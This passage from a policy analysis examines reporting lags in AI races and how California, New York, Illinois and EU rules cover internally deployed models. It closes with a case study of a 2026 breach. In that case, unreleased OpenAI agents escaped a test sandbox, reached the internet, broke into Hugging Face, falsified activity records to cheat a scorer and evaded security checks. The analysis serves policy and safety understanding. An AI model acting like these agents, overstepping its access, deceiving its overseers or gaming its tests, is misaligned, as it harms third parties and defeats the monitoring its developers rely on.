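A reporting law therefore changes the outcome only if L* is shorter than the deployment lag but at least as long as the reporting lag. If developers release their models quickly, rivals learn about them soon enough without the law, and if the reports are too slow, they do not help. If one unit in the example is a year and λ is 0.7, the critical lag is 72 days. The six weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement would then have been short enough for restraint to hold without any report, but the estimated six months that OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it would have been too long.

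The law would also have to cover both firms. A firm's temptation to race depends on how long its rival takes to notice, so a firm that opens itself to inspection reduces only its own temptation.

The state laws contain three intervals that could be values of l. In California, large developers must normally send a state agency a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident, a legally defined category, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. The next table shows the lowest hazard at which pacing would survive in the example if rivals learned of a breach after each of these intervals. It also includes immediate disclosure and a six-month wait for release, for comparison.

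| Time until rivals learn of a breach | Lowest λ if one unit is a year | Lowest λ if one unit is three months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.87 | Just under 1 |
| Three months | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 15 days | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 72 hours | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Immediately | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If one unit of time is a year, replacing a six-month wait with quarterly reports would raise the share of the intermediate range in which pacing survives from about a quarter to a half. Requiring reports within 15 days would raise it to nine-tenths, and cutting the delay further to 72 hours would add little. If one unit is three months, quarterly reports would be nearly useless, and cutting the delay from 15 days to 72 hours would make a substantial difference.

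These comparisons favor the laws because they assume that the reports reach rivals and would reveal racing. The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines apply to incidents, and a developer can double its speed without an incident. The rows for those two deadlines therefore show what deadlines of that length could achieve if legislators applied them to internal progress.

Even the three-month row may be optimistic. A developer that wanted to race would start just after the last date covered by its latest summary, and would then stay hidden for the full three months plus the time it took to write and send the next one. A fixed filing calendar allows this timing, whereas the random observation delays in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* do not.

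Voluntary disclosure has no deadline. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic expects these numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, so rivals could use them to tell restraint from racing. But a rival can't rely on a snapshot unless it knows when the next one is coming. In the model, a commitment to disclose sustains pacing because a firm that plans to race cannot withdraw from the commitment.

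A deadline in days also becomes weaker as AI development speeds up. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, observes that the same calendar gap between internal and public models will then mean a larger gap in capability. In the example, this is the move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. Legislators could avoid this weakening by requiring a report whenever a model passes a capability milestone, although a developer would then have some control over when to test for it.

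Patel also suspects that the calendar gap itself will grow, because preparing a model for release takes effort that a developer could spend building the next one. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported fears that models could become too powerful to release at all. For such a model, L would have no limit, and at intermediate risk only another source of information could sustain pacing.

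### Hidden progress that compounds

The model's most important assumption for internal deployment is that hidden AI systems do nothing until release. Two firms that pace are already working on systems above the current safety threshold, timed so that safety catches up by the release date. This is harmless only if an unreleased system cannot cause a disaster. Patel argues that using a poorly controlled system to build its successor is more dangerous than releasing it. If so, a firm that appeared from its releases to be pacing could be creating risk all along, and its rival would not see it.

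Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that a hidden AI model cannot speed up work on the next one. Full speed is always 1, so the racing firm's lead grows at a steady 1−g per unit of time. If a developer could use a hidden AI model to accelerate its own research, the critical lag would be shorter than the formula gives. The rival also never catches up after a breach, whereas real developers can sometimes close a gap by hiring a competitor's staff or learning from its published work. Allowing for this would lengthen the critical lag, because a temporary lead is worth less than a permanent one. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but the first becomes more important as AI does more of the research.

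The firms are also identical except, at times, in their current capability. A developer with more computing power could have a higher top speed, and one with little income from existing products might have less to lose in a disaster. Each firm would then have its own critical lag, and a reporting deadline would have to suit the shorter one. Adding more firms would probably make restraint harder still, as in the repeated game.

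The analysis also assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability exactly once the lag has passed. In the terms of the previous section, the detection probability is 1 and the false-alarm probability is 0. It also treats capability as a single number, which nobody knows how to measure in practice. Pachocki, of OpenAI, proposed in November 2026 that developers could set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve but identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a rival that watched only this number could miss a developer racing in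 that stage.

Even an evaluator with close access may not be able to give the public an accurate signal. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw confidential evidence of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers." According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator might therefore know about a change within days while competitors received only a broad judgement and had to decide how far to trust it.

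Competitors might not fully trust a developer's report. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, this problem does not arise because the firms observe capability directly. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two laboratories that each receive private warnings of danger and can choose whether to share them. A laboratory may not join in acting on a shared warning because it suspects its rival of exaggerating the risk to slow it down. Rivals can have the same suspicion about a developer's reports of its own restraint, and a shorter reporting deadline would not remove it. If a rival waits for a second report before it believes the first, the effective observation lag under a quarterly rule is six months.

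## What the laws in force require developers to report about internal models

Even a competitor that believes every report may not learn how much a developer has sped up. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that expressly cover internal deployment, but the reports concern the risk of a catastrophe, and a developer can speed up a great deal without having anything new to report. The European Union's rules cover more about automated AI research, but the detailed report is due when a developer places a model on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules apply at all to a model that is never placed on the market.

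### Which developers California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies that train "frontier models," which it defines as general-purpose AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it while the company is improving it in-house. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

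Most of the duties about internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose annual gross revenues, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but the revenue limit could also exempt a well-funded company that trains a frontier model, uses it only for its own research and earns almost nothing from customers. Unless its affiliates' revenues put it over the limit, that company would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state any summary of its internal risks, even if its model were the most capable in the world. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers. The leading companies all sell AI products and presumably exceed the limit, so the exception matters mainly for a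 newcomer.

The computing threshold has a similar weakness, because a developer with more efficient training methods may build a very capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify which developers and models the law covers. Being able to verify this would also help rivals, who can't learn much from a missing report unless they know whether one was due.

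### What California requires for a model in internal use

The fullest public disclosure under SB 53 is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Employees are not third parties, so a company can use a model internally for any length of time without publishing the report. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment either, so the company can also bring in an evaluator such as METR. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview when it gave cybersecurity partners access, if the model exceeded the computing threshold, but its staff had been using the model for six weeks by then.

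Before any release, a large developer must have published a "frontier AI framework," which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Three of the ten required topics deal with unreleased models. The developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally." It must describe how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters an outsider would need to copy the model. It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms, for example by disabling the software that monitors it.

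SB 53 does not define "extensively." Kwon and Casper point out that it gives no guidance on whether extensive use depends on how long staff use the model, how much they use it, or how far the company relies on its output. In practice, each developer can set its own test in its framework, which it is then legally required to follow. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell anyone outside the company that it has reviewed a model and approved it for extensive use.

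A framework only describes procedures, so its text may reveal little about a developer's pace, but rivals could learn more from changes to it. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company had promised to restrict how its internal models run experiments and then dropped the restriction, its competitors would find out within a month. This is the only California duty on internal use that could give rivals a fairly prompt public signal. They would get that signal only if the original promise was specific, because a developer with a vague framework can change its conduct without changing the document.

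The most frequent report is the internal-use summary. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize for the Office of Emergency Services "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The developer must do this every three months unless it specifies "another reasonable schedule" in writing, and the law does not require the office to approve that schedule. Restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer rival developers take to observe each other's actions.

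SB 53 does not list what an internal-use summary must include. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's notice about the state's reporting portal, repeats the statutory rule on timing and specifies no contents. A developer therefore does not have to disclose how many internal models it has, when staff began using them, how they scored on tests or how much computing power they use. The word "any" also limits the summary to assessments the developer has made. If its framework called for one assessment of internal use a year, it would apparently have nothing new to summarize in the other three quarters.

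The definition of catastrophic risk further narrows what developers must report. It covers a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Doubling the speed of AI research is not on the list. A developer might mention the speedup because faster research could make loss of control more likely, but it could also omit it after concluding that its safeguards had kept pace.

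The California Legislature wrote that there was a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research." The internal-use summary is poorly suited to that, because a developer that is racing and one that is pacing itself could honestly send very similar summaries. Even if competitors could read the summaries, which are confidential, the detection probability in the repeated game would be little higher than the false-alarm probability.

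All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm:

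- death or injury after someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights without permission;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category is the most relevant to internal deployment, but it too concerns how a model behaves, so a decision by managers to start racing does not count as an incident.

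The penalty for each violation depends on its seriousness and cannot exceed $1 million, according to AGORA's archived copy of the full statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a developer just above the revenue limit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If each missed internal-use summary counted as one violation, skipping a whole year of quarterly summaries would cost at most $4 million. That would matter little to a company that expected secrecy to give it a lasting lead, although the company might worry more about the publicity.

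SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives the reports some credibility, because a developer that knew of a serious danger could not lawfully deny it. But the ban does not require a developer to disclose how fast it is progressing. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter for internal models that do government work.

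### How New York and Illinois differ

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and then amended it to follow California's SB 53 more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same definitions of deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State.

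Developers send the internal-use summary to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another schedule if the office agrees to it. A developer therefore can't decide alone to lengthen the delay before its internal use becomes visible, at least to the regulator. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. California's 15 days start only on discovery, so the practical difference between the two deadlines may be more than 12 days.

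New York also requires large developers to register. A company may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The requirement applies before any release, so it solves a problem Kwon and Casper identify in California, where officials have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not its models. The office publishes the names of registered developers, so competitors will be able to see who is subject to the law, but not which models they are running.

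The office's power to make rules is probably the most useful difference for monitoring. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency. In principle, it could use this power to require developers to report how much computing power goes to internal research, without waiting for a new law. It is unclear whether it will, and a developer might challenge a rule whose real purpose was to inform its rivals. Penalties for repeated violations are also higher than in California. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. A company that fails to register faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

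Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers do not need a framework or an audit under it until 2028. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives no later date for internal-use summaries, so these appear to be due from 2027. In 2027, Illinois will depend on assessments that developers make under their California and New York frameworks.

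Developers send the summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. As in California, the developer specifies any alternative schedule. The law's sentence on schedules ends with "agreed upon by the Agency," but it is unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule or only to the written updates that accompany it. Illinois has the same penalty limits as New York and a similar 72-hour deadline for incidents, which developers must also report to the state's Attorney General. Developers register annually.

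Illinois differs from California and New York in three ways. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework and reporting rules. Illinois also defines deployment more narrowly, excluding access given to outsiders mainly for "researching" the model, so a developer could share a model with outside research groups without having to publish an Illinois transparency report. Finally, a company can satisfy the whole Illinois act by complying with a federal rule that the agency has designated as equivalent, while California and New York allow this only for their incident-reporting rules. A future federal standard could therefore displace Illinois's internal-use summaries even if it required nothing similar.

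Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. This should make compliance simpler, but it also means the three agencies receive much the same summary. The main gains over California's law alone are faster incident reports, a regulator that can refuse a slow schedule, and New York's power to add requirements.

### Whether the EU rules cover a model that never reaches the market

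The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, while a system combines a model with software, tools and permissions that let it act. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union," which seems to describe internal deployment. But for general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing them on the market.

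This difference is the basis of the narrow reading, on which a company that never offers a model to customers has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models. Article 3(63) supports this reading by excluding models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. So does Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble, which states that the duties start once the model is on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, concedes that these passages appear "to leave no doubt," but argues that the Act covers most internal deployment anyway.

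According to this argument, a company gets little work out of a bare model, so it connects the model to its code, data and computing power, which turns the model into a system. If the company then uses that system in the EU, it has put the system into service. Under Recital 97, when a company integrates its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market." Internal use would therefore bring the model within the Act even if it had no customers. Kwon and Casper accept this argument and conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational internal use.

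The second step depends entirely on Recital 97, and under EU case law a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo uses that rule to reject a broad research exemption in another recital, and a developer could use it against Recital 97. The developer could also quote a different sentence of Recital 97, which exempts a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

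The European Commission takes a similar approach in its guidelines on general-purpose models. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines give as an example of placing a model on the market its use in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites this example more briefly as evidence that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, but it counts only if one of those conditions holds.

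Whether the Act covers a model that does AI research may depend on the word "essential." A model that answers customers' questions behind the scenes is clearly part of a service, but a model that helps design its own successor is a harder case. The successor may become a product, but the company could argue that it could perhaps have built it without the model, only more slowly. That defence should weaken as AI takes over more of the research, so the Act may apply most clearly to the developers whose internal models speed them up the most. The test is awkward for a regulator to apply, however, because the company holds the evidence of how much it depends on the model.

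One of two research exemptions, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a company markets a model or puts a system into service. A developer could describe months of internal use as testing for a future release. Pistillo thinks the exemption ends when internal deployment begins, as do Kwon and Casper, but that moment may be hard to identify because a model can move gradually from experiments to routine work.

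Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company developed specifically for scientific research and development and uses for that "sole purpose." An AI company might claim this exclusion for its research models. Pistillo replies that the preamble distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products, and borrows a test for telling them apart from the EU's chemicals regulation. That regulation treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while efforts to scale up a production process count as product research. By analogy, training a small model to study how AI systems fail would be exempt, but using a model to improve the company's next commercial release would not.

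The analogy is reasonable but not decisive. AI research has no obvious equivalent of a tonne. Other scholars look instead to EU data-protection law, whose preamble gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. Pistillo also leaves open whether a company could qualify for the exemption by putting a general-purpose model into a system it built only for scientific research.

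Location is another obstacle. Article 3(11) refers to own use "in the Union," and most of the relevant research takes place in the United States. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if staff in a European office used the system or research it had produced elsewhere. A company could presumably avoid this by keeping the system and its research away from those employees. If the system's "output" included every product it had helped to build, almost any developer selling in Europe would fall under the Act, but Pistillo's example does not extend to such products.

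Whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models was still an open question in September 2026, when Andrš (2026) wrote *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* after a security incident involving an internal OpenAI model. Andrš concludes that the Act may cover such models and warns that companies cannot assume "what stays in-house stays out of scope." Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, finds that the same incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

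The case that EU law covers internal systems looks fairly strong, but the case that it covers the models inside them is weaker. Monitoring depends on the models, because the duties to assess and report systemic risk apply to them. Pistillo objects that under the narrow reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker, specialized internal systems but not its most capable general-purpose ones. That is a good reason for the Commission or a court to prefer the broad reading, but until one of them does, a developer can reasonably argue that the rules don't cover its internal models.

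The EU's duties on general-purpose models already apply, although Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the law to postpone the requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026).

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk." The Code cannot bring a model within the Act's scope, so it does not settle the dispute over whether the Act covers models that stay in-house permanently. If the company later sells a model, however, the duties also cover the period before release. *Generally Speaking* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) notes that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin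 with the large pre-training run.

Companies that sign the Code agree to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout this lifecycle. They must re-evaluate a model when training or running it takes substantially more computing power, or when it gains new tools or permissions. They may continue to develop or use it only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also report serious incidents, including those that occur before release. Unlike the state laws, the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so a developer that followed it would have to test for the capability most relevant to a race.

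The results go into a Model Report, which is much more informative than an internal-use summary. In it, the developer must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. It must also outline the techniques and resources it plans to use to improve the model over the next six months. A competitor would learn a lot from that outline, and a regulator could compare it with what the company later did.

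The Model Report is due when the developer places the model on the market. Until then, as Kwon and Casper explain, regulators mainly have the developer's safety framework, which describes the developer's procedures in general terms. After release, the developer must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has access to more tools. The developer decides which changes are material. A series of small improvements might never trigger an update, even if together they made the model much more capable.

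The scope dispute also affects when the Model Report is due, and commentators have not fully worked out how. If putting an internal system into service places its model on the market, as Recital 97 suggests, the report is arguably due when internal deployment starts. Kwon and Casper accept the Recital 97 argument but still say that regulators would receive no Model Report for a system that stays internal. They may be giving "placing on the market" its ordinary meaning in the Code. The broad reading would give Europe the earliest and most detailed report of any jurisdiction, while the narrow one would give it none for a model that never went on sale.

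### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with revenue of $500 million, 3% would be $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for a violation, and the gap grows with revenue. The fine is the more relevant sanction for internal deployment, because the threat to block a model would do little to deter a developer that never planned to sell it.

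The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, first used its powers in late August. It sent several developers requests for information about how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use once a model is public, according to Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026). It did not name the recipients, and it left out some companies it was already in close contact with. Answers to the first two questions could include information about internal models, but none of the three questions is about how fast a company is progressing.

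The AI Office could ask a more direct question, such as how much of a developer's research its own models carry out. Kwon and Casper see a general weakness in such powers, because a regulator has to know what to request and from whom. A company might also refuse to answer on the grounds that the Act does not cover its internal models, and that dispute would have to be settled first. Still, a request does not have to wait for the next quarter or for a release, so it is potentially the fastest way for any of these regulators to learn about an internal model.

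### One model under all the laws

Suppose a large developer has staff in all three states and in Europe, and has signed the Code of Practice. It starts training a frontier model in January 2027, begins using the model extensively for its own research on 1 March, and releases it on 1 September.

By January the company has published a safety framework and registered in New York and Illinois, but neither the framework nor the registrations have to mention the new model. On 1 March it reviews the risks under its own framework and files nothing with the states. On the broad reading of the EU Act, it would arguably owe a Model Report then. If it has assessed the risks of internal use by the end of March, it sends the state agencies a summary, which may or may not identify the model. On 1 September the company publishes its transparency report and, on the narrow reading of the EU Act, completes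 its first Model Report.

Unless the company materially changes its framework or voluntarily discloses more, its competitors first learn of the model on 1 September. Their observation lag is six months, the same as it would have been without the laws. The state agencies may know something after one month, but perhaps not enough to tell whether the company is racing.

| Duty | Trigger | Interval or deadline | Content |
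|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028) | Being a large frontier developer | Yearly review; material changes public within 30 days | How the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Internal-use summary (California; New York and Illinois from 2027) | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months or another reasonable schedule, which New York must approve | A summary of the assessment, with no required list of contents |
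| Critical safety incident report (California; New York and Illinois from 2027) | Discovery of an incident in California; reasonable belief in New York and Illinois | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Date, short description and reasons the event qualifies |
| Transparency report (California; New York and Illinois from 2027) | Giving a third party access to a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | Intended uses and restrictions; for large developers, summaries of risk assessments |
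| Registration (New York and Illinois from 2027) | A large developer developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Every two years in New York; yearly in Illinois | Company names, addresses, major owners and contacts |
| Independent audit (Illinois from 2028) | Being a large frontier developer | Yearly | Compliance with the framework and reporting rules |
| Model Report (EU Code of Practice) | Placing a model with systemic risk on the market | At market placement, then after material changes | Test results, capabilities, use in AI development and plans for the next six months |
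| Serious incident report (EU Code of Practice) | A serious incident at any stage of the model's lifecycle | After the incident | An account of the incident |
| Reply to the AI Office (EU AI Act) | A request for information | On request | Whatever the AI Office asks for within its powers |

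## Incident reports as an alarm: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Most of these duties are tied to a schedule or a release date, but an incident report is due when something goes wrong, whether or not the developer has released the model. This makes it the closest of these duties to the alarm in the repeated game. California's incident rule had been in force for six months when an unreleased OpenAI model took part in a break-in at another company.

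### From the first signs to the full account

Hugging Face runs a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability when the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to cheat on the test.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent, a model working on its own over many steps, was using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the same kind of activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents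 had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not yet know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to connect the breach to one of the company's models on 20 July, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

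In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) named two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and "an even more capable pre-release model." A week later it added that the second was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identified an internal-only research model as the main driver of the breach. The difference matters to competitors because a pre-release model suggests that a product is coming soon, whereas they might otherwise never have heard of a prototype that only a few researchers used.

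Also on 26 August, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimated that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

### Whether California's law required a report

SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not establish that either model passed the law's computing threshold. If the prototype did, the reporting duty would cover it even though OpenAI was still testing it, because the duty applies to frontier models at any stage. The breach would also have to fit one of the four categories of critical safety incident listed in the statute, a copy of which is on the legal website Counsel Stack.

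The breach injured nobody, so the two categories that require death or bodily injury do not apply, even though many people would call the models' escape a loss of control.

The breach more closely fits the category for harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. It involved two kinds of conduct listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk: an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. But the risk must also meet the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. Property includes intangible property, so damage to data and code could count toward the total, but Arnold and Llerena, in the legal analysis discussed below, describe the monetary harm as limited.

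An earlier version of the bill might have covered the breach. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, one amendment narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm."

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It requires no harm, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it "far from clear" that the state laws covered the breach.

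They were unsure about deception because the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August assessment provided some evidence that they had. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the agent activity records they evaluated. This makes deception easier to argue, but the agents were mainly trying to mislead the test's automated scorer, and OpenAI could reply that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the assessors also found that agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, which fits the statute's wording better.

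The exclusion for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior," meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably does not apply. OpenAI could respond that a hacking test run with reduced safeguards encourages a model to get around controls. That defence would not cover the first messages in May, because the agents left them during training runs.

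The risk condition is the hardest to meet. The breach showed that a group of models could carry out a complex attack that nobody had ordered, and OpenAI later called it a "warning shot." But Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability also increase the potential harm from an agent's actions, and that this breach was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. The statute's definitions also lack a baseline for judging whether the risk has increased, so a developer that had already rated its model as dangerous could argue that an incident merely confirmed its assessment.

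KQED concludes that the law did not require a report. It describes the duty as covering only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception category. Its conclusion may still be right because of the risk condition. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state also said that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena's more cautious view fits the statute better, since a court could reasonably find that all the conditions were met. In practice, however, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported, and it can defend a decision not to report.

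OpenAI may have filed a report anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but incident reports are confidential, so competitors cannot tell whether it used California's reporting system.

Even a clear duty to report would have added little in July. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15-day deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The report could also have been very brief. Under the reporting rules, also on Counsel Stack, a developer may amend its report if it learns more later but does not have to, so a correction like OpenAI's of 28 July would have been optional.

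A report could have warned the state before the break-in only if the earlier signs had been reportable. A 15-day deadline counted from 26 May, around when the internal team noticed the agents' activity, would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the break-in. Counted from the alert of 27 June, it would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it been in force, would have required a report on that alert by 30 June. But the earlier events were even less likely than the breach itself to meet the risk condition.

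### Whether Article 55 of the EU AI Act applied

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk to report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay." The Next Web points out that this duty applies once a company has placed a model on the market, which OpenAI had not done with the research prototype. Internal use could count as placing a model on the market under the broader reading of the Act described in the previous section, but OpenAI could describe a prototype under test as ordinary research.

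The EU has a stronger claim with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that OpenAI had placed it on the European market. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents running on this model also executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than customers get, but removing filters does not obviously turn it into a different model. Herbosch judged this incident reportable under the Act. OpenAI might still dispute that it was "serious" in the legal sense, and in July the Commission could not yet fine a company for failing to report.

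If the breach falls under Article 55 only because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, the EU reporting duty depended on chance. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that it had no duty to report the breach to the AI Office.

### How the facts came out

| Route | What became public | Date | Days after the break-in began |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | An AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face | 16 July | 5 |
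| OpenAI's first statement | OpenAI's models were responsible | 21 July | 10 |
| OpenAI's update | One of them was a prototype not meant for release | 28 July | 17 |
| OpenAI's technical report | The prototype was the main driver; staff had seen signs in May and June | 26 August | 46 |
| Outside assessors | How the agents worked together and why they joined the attack | 26 August | 46 |
| State attorneys general | California sued OpenAI | 16 November (news report) | 128 |

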